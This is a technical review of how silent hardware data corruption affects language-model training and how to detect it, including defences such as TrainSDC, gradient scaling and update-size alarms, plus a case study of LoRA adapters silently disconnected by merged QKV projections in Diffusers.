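The residual addition then makes the error smaller in relative terms. For example, if the residual stream is ten times as long as the attention output and an error changes the attention output by half its length, R_x is 0.5 at the attention output but only about 0.05 in the stream. Xia and colleagues measured strong attenuation both after softmax and after the addition, and concluded that monitoring the loss and activation sizes can miss errors in queries and keys.

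The error has another way into the weights, through the gradient. *FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced a widely used GPU routine for attention, derives the gradient for the query of token i. Leaving out the constant scale factor, it is

dq_i = Σ_j P_ij (dP_ij − D_i) k_j

Here P_ij is the attention weight that token i gives token j, dP_ij is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and D_i is the weighted average of dP_ij over row i. The keys k_j are direct factors in the query's gradient, so a wrong key also affects that gradient without passing through softmax. Queries enter each key's gradient in the same way. Wrong attention weights also distort the gradients for the values, because each value's gradient is weighted by the attention its token received.

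An extreme error partly cancels itself in this formula. If one token has all the weight, D_i equals that token's dP_ij, so its term is zero, and the other terms are zero because their weights are zero. A moderate error leaves the weight spread over several tokens and produces a wrong, nonzero gradient. AdamW's running average of gradients then carries the effect into later steps. At the common setting of 0.9, a gradient's contribution to the average takes about seven steps to halve.

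Xia and colleagues attribute the lasting damage to the altered attention, which influences later updates. Their measurements of R_x follow the error forward through the network and support their explanation of how it stays hidden. They did not trace the error into the gradients and weights, so their explanation of the lasting damage relies on the final losses and on formulas like the one above.

Part of the final deviation may have little to do with attention. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) shows that early in training, extremely small perturbations make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. The runs in *TrainSDC* began roughly a thousand steps into training, when some of this sensitivity may remain. It could enlarge all the final deviations, but it would not by itself explain why errors in queries and keys lead to the largest ones,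 since errors in every component perturb the run.

### Why errors in gradients behave differently

When Xia and colleagues corrupted gradients instead of forward outputs, most components gave similarly large deviations. Backpropagation is linear in the gradient, so a gradient that is a thousand times too large makes a contribution a thousand times too large to everything computed from it. Nothing in the backward pass limits this error the way softmax limits a score. Gradient clipping happens only after backpropagation, and it shrinks the correct gradients too if one corrupted value dominates the overall norm.

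How much a bit flip changes a gradient depends on the number format. Bfloat16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and seven for a fraction f, and represents ordinary numbers as

±1.f × 2^(E − 127)

Bit j of the exponent contributes 2^j to E. Flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. The factors for j from 0 to 4 are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and the factor for j = 5 is about 4.3 billion. A flip in the fraction changes the number by at most half its value.

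A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has a stored exponent of 107, or 01101011 in binary, where bit 4 (counting from zero at the right) is 0. Flipping that bit raises the stored exponent to 123 and the gradient to 2⁻⁴, or 0.0625, which is 65,536 times too large. The same flip would reduce a correct gradient of 0.0625 to about one millionth. Losing one gradient out of millions hardly changes an update, but one that is 65,536 times too large can dominate it. Gradients are mostly small, so a flip is more likely to hit a 0 and enlarge them.

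*Exploring Silent Data Corruption* flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications throughout training, and its results match these factors. Flipping exponent bits 0 to 2, which changes a number by at most a factor of 16, had no measurable effect on the evaluation loss. Flipping bits 3 and 4 raised the loss by more than it varied between seeds, and flipping bits 5 to 7 led to NaN. Flipping sign or fraction bits made no noticeable difference.

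The effect also depended on how often the faults occurred. In one backward-pass computation, flipping exponent bit 6 at every step gave an evaluation loss of 7.38 after 1,000 steps, compared with 4.30 without faults. Flipping it at one step in ten gave a loss of 4.77, one in a hundred gave 4.33, and one in a thousand gave 4.30.

### Three defences

Xia and colleagues designed a separate defence for each way an error can spread, and the name *TrainSDC* also refers to the combined system.

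In every layer, the system computes the queries and keys twice, including any normalization and the rotary position step. Storing both results in full would take a lot of memory, so the system reduces each tensor to a 128-bit fingerprint. It combines the bits of all the numbers with XOR, so a single flipped bit changes the result. Flips in the same bit of two numbers could cancel, so for half of the fingerprint the system first mixes each number with its position in the tensor. If the two fingerprints differ, the system discards the gradients collected for that step and repeats the step before updating the weights.

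For other errors in the forward pass, the system measures how much the residual stream grows when a layer adds its output:

g = log RMS(x_out) − log RMS(x_in)

RMSNorm already computes the root mean square (RMS), so the check needs little extra work. It relies on data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a copy of the same model and processes different text, so RMS growth should be similar on all GPUs. For each GPU, the program subtracts the median growth on the other GPUs from that GPU's growth and compares the difference with its usual spread over the last 64 steps. To limit false alarms, the most deviant GPU must also deviate clearly more than the next one.

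Suppose the RMS rises from 10 to 10.5 on five GPUs and from 10 to 12 on the sixth. The growth is 0.049 on the five and 0.182 on the sixth, which corresponds to an excess of about 14%. After calibration, the minimum thresholds for this excess were between 0.7% and 3.3% in the deeper layers but between 21% and 34% in the first layer, so the check is much less sensitive there. It also measures only size, so it would not detect an error that changes the stream's direction but not its length.

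The system multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before backpropagation, which makes every gradient 2¹⁵ times larger, and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before clipping. Scaling by a power of two changes only the exponent, so the update stays the same as long as no number leaves the range of the format. The gradient of 2⁻²⁰ from the example becomes 2⁻⁵, with an exponent of 122, or 01111010, in which bit 4 is 1 instead of 0. The same flip now reduces the gradient to 2⁻²¹, which becomes 2⁻³⁶ after the division. This is close to zero, whereas without scaling the flip would have raised the gradient to 0.0625.

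Exponent bits 4, 5 and 6 are all 1 for magnitudes from 2⁻¹⁵ to just under 2. Multiplying by 2¹⁵ moves gradients between 2⁻³⁰ and 2⁻¹⁴ into that range. The highest exponent bit is 0 for every magnitude below 2, so scaling does not protect against flips in that bit. Flipping it in a number between 1 and 2 produces infinity or NaN, and a larger scale factor would bring more gradients close to that range.

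Xia and colleagues chose 2¹⁵ by recording the exponents of clean gradients and estimating the expected amplification for each possible factor. Across nine candidate factors, these estimates correlated fairly well with the measured damage on one test model (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less clearly on the other (0.65, with about a 7% probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance). The factor does not need to change often. In 154 saved checkpoints of another model, Pythia-1B, 2¹⁵ remained suitable from step 4,000 to step 78,000, and 2¹³ from then until training ended at step 143,000.

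### Results on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B

For the evaluation, Xia and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B architectures from random weights on six GPUs. All runs continued from the same checkpoint for 814 steps and included 813 injection events. Each event corrupted either 10 or 100,000 numbers, and events occurred in both the forward and backward passes. The table gives the final loss deviation in nats for both intensities.

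| Protection | Llama: 10 / 100,000 | Qwen: 10 / 100,000 | Added time per step: Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 / not finite | 0.0230 / not finite | none |
| Alarm on loss spikes | 0.0172 / 0.115 | 0.0217 / 0.125 | about 0% |
| Check for Inf and NaN | 0.0172 / 0.118 | 0.0230 / 0.127 | about 0% |
| Check of update size | 0.0108 / 0.0054 | 0.0139 / 0.0038 | 12.1% / 11.2% |
| TrainSDC | −0.00004 / 0.0006 | 0.000004 / 0.0006 | 1.65% / 6.76% |

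The usual monitors barely helped when each event corrupted ten numbers. On Llama, an alarm on loss spikes and a check for invalid values each left the deviation at 0.0172, the same as with no protection. When each event corrupted 100,000 numbers, they kept the run from ending in invalid values but still left a gap of more than 0.1 nats.

The update-size check comes from *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* and looks for sudden jumps in how far the optimizer moves the weights. With this check, the remaining deviation was smaller after heavier errors than after light ones, presumably because heavier errors cause clearer jumps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* reports that the check adds roughly 1% to training time, far below the 11% to 12% in the table, so the table's comparison of added training times may depend on how Xia and colleagues implemented the check.

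With *TrainSDC*, the final loss stayed within 0.0001 nats of the clean twin for ten corrupted numbers and within 0.001 for 100,000. The weights also stayed closer to the twin's. At the lower intensity, the unprotected Llama's weights ended 0.69% away, and protection reduced this to 0.03%. The added time of 1.65% to 6.76% applies only to steps without faults, since repeating a step takes extra time. False alarms would add little, as there was one in 1,628 clean steps.

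When each defence was tested alone, the check on queries and keys helped little. With ten numbers per event, it reduced the final deviation only from 0.0172 to 0.0169 on Llama and from 0.0230 to 0.0215 on Qwen. Gradient scaling alone reduced it to 0.0003 and 0.0011, so most of the damage in this test came from the backward pass. The roughly 400 forward errors in each run, including those outside the queries and keys, probably caused most of the deviation that remained after scaling. On Llama, the remaining deviation was smaller than the difference between clean runs of the smaller models.

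Heavy errors required all three defences. When each event corrupted 100,000 numbers, training with scaling alone ended in invalid values, and training with either forward check alone still deviated by about 0.1 nats.

The forward checks also missed many errors. With ten corrupted numbers per event, they caught 43% of errors on Llama and 41% on Qwen; with 100,000, they caught 86% and 78%. The final loss stayed close to that of the clean run even at the lower intensity, so most of the missed errors must have had little effect on it.

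However, while the system caught every error injected into the queries and keys, 231 of the 797 errors it missed were in the attention scores or weights, which the program computes immediately afterwards. The system missed the same number of attention-weight errors at all three intensities tested, which suggests that neither check responds to them at all. An error in a score passes through the same softmax as an error in a key, so it should be just as hard to detect later.

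FlashAttention could help close part of this gap because it already computes the scores a second time during the backward pass, to save memory. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that compares fingerprints of the two computations, so it checks the scores without calculating them a third time.

### Small models and heavy errors

Every model in these experiments was small and early in training. Llama and Qwen had processed about 100 million tokens by the end. On unprotected Llama, a loss deviation of 0.0172 accompanied a 4.04 rise in perplexity on held-out text. These figures imply a perplexity of roughly 230, which is very high for a language model.

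In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated hardware defects in 7,664 training runs of two GPT-2 models and found that defects that began earlier in training did more damage. The ranking of components in *TrainSDC* could also differ in other layers, since the main experiment tested one layer per model and only SmolLM2 was tested at a second layer.

The injected errors were far heavier than those in ordinary training. Google estimated that SDC affected its Gemini training runs every one to two weeks, whereas these evaluation runs had an error at almost every step. Flipping four random bits in a 16-bit bfloat16 number changes at least one exponent bit in 96% of cases, so nearly every corrupted number changed by a factor of two or more.

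Tyagi and colleagues instead derived their errors from a simulation of an NVIDIA H100 GPU's circuits. Those errors often affected neighbouring numbers, in a small patch or a whole row, and the injection was weighted towards single-bit flips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the severity of errors varied widely among real defective machines.

The final deviation is also a fragile measure because it uses the loss at a single step. Clean runs of SmolLM2 differed by up to 0.0093 nats during training but by at most 0.000456 nats at the last step, about 20 times less. If clean runs happened to agree unusually well at that step, the ratios would be too high. Averaging over the last few dozen steps would be a safer way to rank components.

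Other studies neither confirm nor contradict the finding about queries and keys. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* found that errors in the forward pass had almost no measurable effect on the evaluation loss. But it compared that effect with the variation between seeds, which was 0.006 nats, about 13 times the clean range for SmolLM2, so it could have missed a lasting deviation of the size discussed here. It also found that the weights differed from the clean twin's after every kind of error it injected. Tyagi and colleagues found forward outputs vulnerable, but they did not separate queries and keys from the rest of attention. They also counted a run as changed only if its perplexity moved by more than 1%, or about 0.01 nats.

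The largest practical doubt about *TrainSDC* is how well it handles errors that repeat. It computes queries and keys twice on the same GPU and assumes that the two results will not contain the same error. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues also turned off error injection whenever the system repeated a step. But all 18 SDC incidents that Lei and colleagues detected in 35 million GPU-hours came from lasting defects, which caused repeated errors on the same GPUs, though not on every run.

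In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed the workloads that had exposed 23 defective GPUs. The share of replays with a wrong result ranged from 100% on some GPUs to 0.000001% on others. Comparing two computations on the same GPU misses an error only if the error recurs identically. The chance of that is negligible for a defect that rarely shows, and Lei and colleagues caught 12 of their 18 incidents by comparing repeated computations. But a GPU that makes the same mistake every time would always pass this check, and the error would show only in a comparison with another GPU.

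## Defective machines that give the same loss but different weights

Researchers choose where and how often to inject faults, so fault injection experiments don't establish how training goes on defective hardware. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues at Harvard and Amazon trained language models on 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. The pretraining loss was almost exactly the same as on a healthy server, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's.

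### Pairing each defective server with a healthy one

Each server, or node, holds several AI accelerators. The provider tests every node with a stress test and a short training job whose correct results are known. It repeats the tests whenever a customer returns a node. Some of the 15 defective nodes passed at first and began to fail only after use in training.

Ordinary training runs differ slightly even on sound hardware, because floating-point rounding makes (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c) and parallel processors do not always add in the same order. Ma and colleagues removed this variation with the XLA compiler, which fixes the order of all instructions. They confirmed that healthy nodes then gave identical results, so they could attribute any difference on a defective node to its hardware.

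A single error alters every later computation, which makes new errors hard to tell from the effects of old ones. Ma and colleagues therefore copied correct values from the healthy node to the defective one at different intervals. To study single layers, they compared the output of every attention and feed-forward layer, then overwrote the defective node's values so the next layer started from correct input. They did the same in the backward pass. To study single optimizer steps, they let the whole step run, compared the gradients, and overwrote only the updated weights. To study a stretch of training, they copied nothing and let the errors accumulate.

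### Large errors in a layer, small errors in the gradient

In the layer-by-layer comparison, three of the 15 nodes made no errors. On the worst, Node 11, an average of 2.9% of the numbers in the attention outputs were wrong. On Node 14, the average was about one in 15 billion. The errors came in bursts, with long stretches without errors between them.

Individual errors could be enormous. At the worst moment on Node 10, the wrong values in an attention output were off by an average of 1,120 times their correct size. In the backward pass on Node 9, the worst average was more than a trillion times the correct size.

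On every node that made errors in the forward pass, wrong numbers were more common in attention outputs than in feed-forward outputs, typically 5 to 160 times more common. A wrong key or value in attention can change the outputs of all later tokens, whereas a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. The same number of hardware errors would therefore spoil more of an attention output, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the hardware fails more often during attention.

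For single optimizer steps, Ma and colleagues trained a model of the size of Llama 3 8B and measured

‖g_faulty − g_clean‖₂ / ‖g_clean‖₂

where g is the gradient of all the weights. The largest value at any step was 5.1%, on Node 11. On the median node, the worst step had an error of 0.8%. That is modest, since every batch is a random sample of text and gives a somewhat different gradient anyway.

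All 15 nodes made errors in this test, including the three that had made none before. Node 14, which had rarely failed in the layer-by-layer comparison, produced a wrong gradient at every step. Ma and colleagues suspect that the constant copying in that comparison slowed the accelerators, and that these defects show up less often under a lighter load. If so, single layers produce errors more often in normal training than they did in the comparison.

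The load may also partly explain why checksums failed. For a matrix product C = AB, the row sums of C should equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. Ma and colleagues added this check to the model's linear layers, and it raised frequent alarms on only one of the defective nodes. The extra work of checking may have suppressed some errors, others may have been too small to distinguish from rounding, and some probably occurred outside matrix multiplication. In bfloat16, the usual training format, rounding was so coarse that the check raised false alarms on healthy nodes.

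### What weight drift shows

When Ma and colleagues stopped copying values, they trained for 2,500 steps, or about 2.6 billion tokens. As far as one can tell from the plotted curves, the loss matched that of a twin run, but the weights drifted apart. On Node 13, the weights were identical to the twin's until step 450 and then quickly diverged.

Two healthy runs with different seeds end with very different weights because they start from different weights and read the text in a different order, so a difference in weights alone doesn't indicate a fault. The defective run and its twin share the same starting weights, text order and order of arithmetic, so the distance between their weights should be exactly zero. Any difference proves that the hardware made an error, and the first step at which it appears shows when the error occurred. An engineer who knew that Node 13 first went wrong at step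 450 could discard the later checkpoints and keep the earlier ones.

The size of the distance is much less informative, because the weights drifted at a similar rate on most nodes although the nodes' error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error pushes the run onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate. This fits the early sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found. A harmless difference in rounding would probably start the same kind of drift, but Ma and colleagues had no such run for comparison. Some of the distance may not affect the model's behaviour, since the query and key matrices can change while their product, which determines the attention scores, stays the same.

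Ma and colleagues describe the models as converging to different optima, but the runs were too short to support that claim. They covered only the first 2,500 steps of a schedule designed for 100,000, and the learning rate was still rising for 2,000 of those steps.

### Whether the models were worse

Ma and colleagues did not test the drifted models on benchmarks or fine-tune them, so the study does not show whether those models were any worse. They instead fine-tuned a sound open model, Mistral-7B, on every node, using six sets of multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned it again on a healthy node with the training data in a different order. The table compares some of the nodes across the three experiments. CosmosQA is a reading comprehension test.

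| Node | Wrong numbers in attention outputs | Largest gradient error | Accuracy on CosmosQA after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 0 | 90.8% |
| Healthy, other data order | none | 0 | 89.5% |
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 3.7% | 90.5% |
| 6 | 1 in 580 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% | 89.7% |

Most defective nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's model. Models from two of them, Nodes 2 and 12, gave exactly the same answers as the healthy node's model on all six tests. Models from the other defective nodes often gave different answers. On CosmosQA, models from defective nodes other than Node 6 disagreed with the healthy node's model on up to 6.2% of questions, compared with 6.7% for the model trained on reordered data.

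Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption caused no more disagreement than a new data order. Their results support this on five of the six tests if we exclude Node 6. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, models from six nodes exceeded the reordered run's 14.6% disagreement, and one reached 21.5%. All six were more accurate than the healthy node's model, so their disagreement was not a sign of damage. The comparison also relies on a single reordered run, which is weak evidence of how much disagreement is normal.

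Node 6 was the exception. Its loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the finished model got every question wrong. It also scored zero on RACE, another reading test. On Nodes 4 and 7 the loss jumped in the middle of the run, and training had time to recover. An alarm on the loss would have caught all three cases. But Node 6 had not looked dangerous in the earlier measurements, where it made few errors in single layers and its gradients were among the more accurate.

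### Conditions under which errors raise the loss

Three of the same researchers later looked for conditions in which corruption does raise the loss. They trained a model with 24 layers and a width of 2,304 on 12 defective nodes, for 5,000 steps. With cautious settings, the worst node finished at 2.679 nats and the healthy node at 2.6745. Some defective nodes finished lower than the healthy one. The gap of 0.0045 is less than twice the standard deviation between seeds in the OpenEuroLLM runs, though those models were much smaller.

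The same defective nodes did more harm under less stable training settings. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the healthy node's final loss to 2.613, but one run on a defective node diverged, and the number of defective nodes with a loss more than 0.5% above the healthy node's rose from zero to five. Lengthening AdamW's running average of squared gradients also made training less stable, and in the most extreme setting the worst node's final loss was 3.1% above the healthy node's.

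Much of the danger was in the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value. When training kept the high learning rate but started from a healthy checkpoint saved after warm-up, the worst node's loss was only 0.05% above the healthy node's. But when training started from a post-warm-up checkpoint trained with other settings, five nodes again finished with losses more than 0.5% higher, although the healthy node's loss showed no large spikes over the same period.

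Model size mainly affected whether errors occurred at all. One node made no errors at a model width of 1,024 but made some at 2,048. Another made none with the default model, trained almost normally at a width of 4,096, and produced NaN at 6,144. That last run diverged after about 1,500 steps, even with the NaN steps skipped. A machine can therefore pass a test with a small model and still corrupt a large one.

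### A detector that watches the size of updates

A production run has no fault-free duplicate to compare with, and comparing its machines with one another catches only some errors. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023) explain why in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, drawing on their experience at the AI company Adept. In data-parallel training, the machines add their gradients together, and each one then updates its own copy of the weights. If a machine makes an error during the update, its copy differs from the others, and comparing checksums of the weights reveals the error. If the error is in the machine's gradient, it enters the sum, so all machines make the same wrong update and their checksums match.

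In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao at the Technical University of Berlin looked for the effect of such an error on the update itself. They trained LLaMA models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Their tool flips a bit in an input to a matrix-multiply instruction just before the instruction runs and restores the bit afterwards, so the error spreads only through the result.

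AdamW moves each weight by about η m/(√v + ε), where m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square, η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. The detector computes the root mean square of these movements for each group of weights and takes the largest, R_t. It raises an alarm at step t if

|R_t − R_{t−1}| > μ / (α √ΔG_t)

Here μ is the average change in R during warm-up, ΔG_t is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. With the chosen α of 0.05, the threshold is 10μ if the norm rises by 4 and 200μ if it rises by 0.01. An infinite or NaN gradient norm also triggers the alarm. After an alarm, the program recomputes the step.

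In their main test, Altenbernd and colleagues trained each model for 10,000 steps and injected a fault lasting up to five steps about once every 100 steps. Without protection, the final evaluation loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 on the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 on the middle one and from 3.26 to 3.34 on the largest. These gaps are many times the variation between seeds, so the loss was not normal by that standard. Each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. With detection and recomputation, all three losses matched their fault-free values to two decimal places.

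This was a favourable test for the detector because the injected faults changed numbers by a factor of 65,536 or about 4.3 billion, in the two backward-pass computations where errors did the most damage. The gradient errors on Amazon's defective nodes were at most 5.1% of the gradient and would rarely make the update jump, so the detector would probably miss the slow drift that Ma and colleagues observed. Altenbernd and colleagues accept this, since they set out to catch harmful updates and ignore harmless noise.

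The formula has other gaps. If the gradient norm stays level or falls, ΔG_t is zero and the threshold becomes infinite, so even a large jump in the update raises no alarm. A fault that is already active during warm-up inflates μ and makes the detector less sensitive for the rest of the run. Errors in the forward pass barely changed the gradient norm in these experiments, and softmax hides errors in queries and keys especially well.

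Altenbernd and colleagues, like Xia and colleagues, stopped injecting faults while the program repeated a step, so they did not test a GPU that produces the same error twice. They also did not test training on several GPUs or faults outside matrix multiplication.

### How often corruption occurs in large runs

*Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on the Gemini models, estimates one case of silent data corruption every week or two. Tyagi and colleagues note that Meta attributed six interruptions to such corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs. That is one every nine days. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts these at 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in that training. Counts of interruptions leave out any corruption that did not stop the job.

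The most recent production figures come from Lei and colleagues at ByteDance, who report 18 incidents involving 13 GPUs. That is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss, so a team that relied on visible failures would have noticed about one incident every seven weeks on a job of that size.

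The rate also depends on how long a company has been looking. ByteDance found 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, after it had removed many of the defective GPUs. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the system checked only a sample of matrix multiplications and did not cover every operation. Other tests found one more faulty GPU.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's training program repeated about 0.25% of steps because their metrics looked suspicious, and that 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware error, or about one confirmed error in 6,700 steps. Google locates the faulty device by comparing checksums of intermediate results, which requires the repeated step to give exactly the same result on healthy hardware. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists such repeatability among the key features of Google's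 machines. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, so production runs can now use the principle behind Amazon's comparison with almost no slowdown.

Testing machines before a run misses many defects. Zheng and colleagues found that a quarter of the defects appeared before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Meta's directed tests take 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines (Meta, 2025), so a new defect could corrupt a training run for weeks before the faulty machine is tested.

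How long a test must run is less clear. Elsen and colleagues ran the same deterministic training job on every machine and found the faulty one within 1,000 seconds. In their experience, errors almost never appear for the first time after 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). Lei and colleagues had a faulty GPU on which only one of 50 identical training runs gave a different loss, and on some GPUs days passed between errors. Short tests would mostly find defects that show up quickly, which may explain why Elsen and colleagues almost never saw errors first appear later.

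### Training models to tolerate faulty arithmetic

A model can learn to work with persistent hardware errors, although the usual response is to remove the defective hardware. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models of up to 930 million parameters with simulated faults in the matrix products of their attention and feed-forward layers. In every forward pass, the program divided each row of the affected matrices into blocks of four numbers and set each block to zero with probability p, which ranged from 0 to 0.2. The finished models also ran with the same kind of fault.

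To measure the cost, McCourt and colleagues asked how large a fault-free model would need to be to reach the same loss. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, they solved

L(0, η, D) = L(p, N, D)

for η, the size of the equivalent fault-free model. The ratio η/N is the share of the model that still does useful work. It first fell as models grew and then rose again beyond a certain size, so larger models lost a smaller share of their capacity to the faults. Training also needed more text as p increased.

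Models trained without faults performed poorly when faults occurred during use. At high enough fault rates, those trained on more text performed worse than those trained on less. Models trained with faults kept almost all their capacity as long as the fault rate during use was no higher than during training.

A transformer can therefore learn to compensate for a permanent rate of arithmetic errors. It is less certain that it could compensate for a defective GPU of the kind Amazon and ByteDance found. The simulated hardware detects its own errors and replaces them with zeros, so the model never receives a number a thousand times too large. Although the simulated faults fell in new places for every sequence, which McCourt and colleagues consider harder to learn than the fixed quirks of one device, they affected only the forward pass. In the Berlin experiments, nearly all the measurable damage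 came from errors in the backward pass.

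## Query, key and value projections that were unused or duplicated

In one fault, a fine-tuning program attached its trainable weights to projections that the model no longer used. In another, a language model began training with two copies of the same weights where it should have had two different halves. Neither fault involved defective hardware or wrong arithmetic, so checksums and repeated computations, which can expose a defective GPU, would have found nothing.

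### Adapters on projections that the model no longer runs

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for diffusion models, which generate images and video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Many of these models use attention, and the library can merge the QKV projections of an attention layer into one matrix:

x [W_Q W_K W_V] = [xW_Q xW_K xW_V]

A GPU usually runs one large multiplication faster than three smaller ones. The developer sayakpaul added an option to merge the query, key and value projections in the image model Flux in *fuse_qkv_projection() to Flux*, and measured 8.456 seconds with merging and 11.492 seconds without it on an A100 GPU, or 26% less time.

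The trouble starts when someone merges the projections and then fine-tunes the model with LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to frozen weight matrices. Jahan and colleagues use issue 11903 from the Diffusers repository as the motivating example in their 2026 paper on fault diagnosis. Their simplified version of the code does the following:

```
set-up       create q_proj, k_proj and v_proj
merge        copy their weights into a new layer, to_qkv
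every step   compute to_qkv(x) and split the result into q, k and v
fine-tuning  attach LoRA adapters to q_proj and v_proj
```

The merge copies the weights once and leaves the original projections in place, but the model then runs only the merged layer. The LoRA library finds its targets by name, so it attaches adapters to q_proj and v_proj, which the model no longer calls. According to Jahan and colleagues, the run finishes without exceptions or invalid values and the loss decreases. The only visible sign of the fault is that fine-tuning doesn't change what the model does. A tool that inspects the list of parameters would also miss the fault, because the original projections are still there with the right names and shapes.

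### What could lower the loss

An adapter changes the output of a projection from Wx to

Wx + (α/r) BAx

where W is the frozen matrix, A and B are the small trainable ones, r is the number of rows in A, and α is a fixed setting. B normally starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes it.

Automatic differentiation records the operations of the forward pass and works backwards through that record from the loss. The bypassed projections take no part in the forward pass, so the record contains no path from the loss to their adapters, and the derivative of the loss with respect to A and B is zero. PyTorch leaves these gradients empty instead of storing zeros, and its optimizers skip any weight whose gradient is empty. In a standard PyTorch setup, the adapters would therefore not be updated at all, and B would still be exactly zero after the last step. Jahan and colleagues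 write instead that LoRA updates parameters that no longer affect the output.

Gradients cannot flow through the copying step either, because it runs only once and with gradient tracking off. If the program rebuilt the merged matrix from the three originals at every step, gradients would reach the originals and the adapters could work.

The falling loss therefore needs another explanation. The usual LoRA library freezes every weight outside the adapters. If all the adapters are on bypassed projections, the loss does not depend on any trainable weight, and PyTorch raises an error during the backward pass. As described, the example should crash at its first training step unless something else requires gradients. For instance, some memory-saving setups track gradients for the model's inputs, so the backward pass runs without changing any weights.

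More likely, some adapters still worked. Many diffusion models have two kinds of attention layer. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the image. In cross-attention, the queries come from the image but the keys and values come from the text prompt, so a program can merge only the key and value projections. The code for the video model Wan, which a-r-r-o-w and Nair rewrote in *Wan single file implementation*, merges all three projections in self-attention but only the key and value projections in cross-attention. Its cross-attention layers therefore still use the original query projection after merging.

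Each block of Wan has one self-attention layer and one cross-attention layer. If a user merged the projections and attached adapters to the queries and values of both layers, only one of the four adapters in each block would train, the one on the cross-attention queries. If the user also adapted the keys and the output projections, three of eight would train. The run would finish without an error, and its loss would fall, though probably less than it should.

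Chance is another possible explanation. A diffusion model's loss usually measures how well it predicts the noise added to an image, and the program picks the amount of noise at random. The loss therefore varies a lot between batches, and a short run can appear to improve when nothing has changed. Jahan and colleagues give no loss values for the example, so either explanation could be right.

If none of the adapters work, the loss is normal only in the weakest sense that its curve has no visible jump. A stricter comparison takes unusually little work here because the original model serves as the baseline. An engineer can compute the loss of the original and fine-tuned models on the same images with the same noise. If the two losses are identical to the last digit, training has had no effect.

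### Why the original projections stay in the model

Jahan and colleagues treat the failure to delete the original projections as the fault. Deleting them would at least make the problem visible, because the LoRA library would stop when it couldn't find q_proj. But in a copy of Diffusers' attention code saved in May 2026, merging still keeps the originals, and the function that reverses the merge needs them, because it deletes the merged layer and goes back to them. If the developers have dealt with issue 11903, they did so without removing the old projections in that code.

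The same design also loses the results of training if someone trains the merged layer and then reverses the merge. The program discards the trained layer and restores the projections from before the merge, again without an error. Splitting the trained matrix back into three parts would avoid this and make it safe to delete the originals.

A smaller repair would be to reject adapters on layers with merged projections. The code already has a flag marking these layers, so the check would need only one condition and an exception for cross-attention queries, where an adapter still works.

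Software can also convert the adapters to fit the merged layer. Three separate adapters of rank r fit exactly into one adapter of rank 3r, with the three A matrices stacked vertically and the three B matrices placed along a diagonal. A GitHub pull request for the image model Flux2 (CalamitousFelicitousness, 2026) converts adapters by merging their weights whenever an earlier adapter has left the model's own projections merged.

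### Changing the adapter to see whether the output changes

The simplest test for an unused adapter is to set its weight to a huge value and check whether the model's output changes. The forum thread *Loading LORA weights does not change anything* recommends this for Flux, after confirming that the adapters have loaded. The thread also lists other causes of unchanged output. For example, version 0.32.2 of Diffusers fixed an error in loading adapters into Flux models with 4-bit weights. The test is a good first step because it detects a disconnected adapter whatever the cause.

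Image generation starts from random noise, so the two runs being compared must use the same seed, and two runs with no change should first give the same image. A new adapter, unlike a trained one, has a B matrix of zeros, so multiplying its effect by a thousand still gives zero, and a working adapter would look disconnected. For a new adapter, the engineer should put random numbers into B instead of scaling its effect.

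Testing all the adapters together can also mislead. In the Wan example, the test would pass with three quarters of the adapters disconnected, because the remaining quarter would still change the image. Changing one adapter at a time avoids this. For a large model, it is quicker to run a single training step and list the trainable weights whose gradients are empty. At that first step, a working adapter has a nonzero gradient for B and a gradient of exactly zero for A, because B is still zero. A disconnected adapter has no gradient for either.

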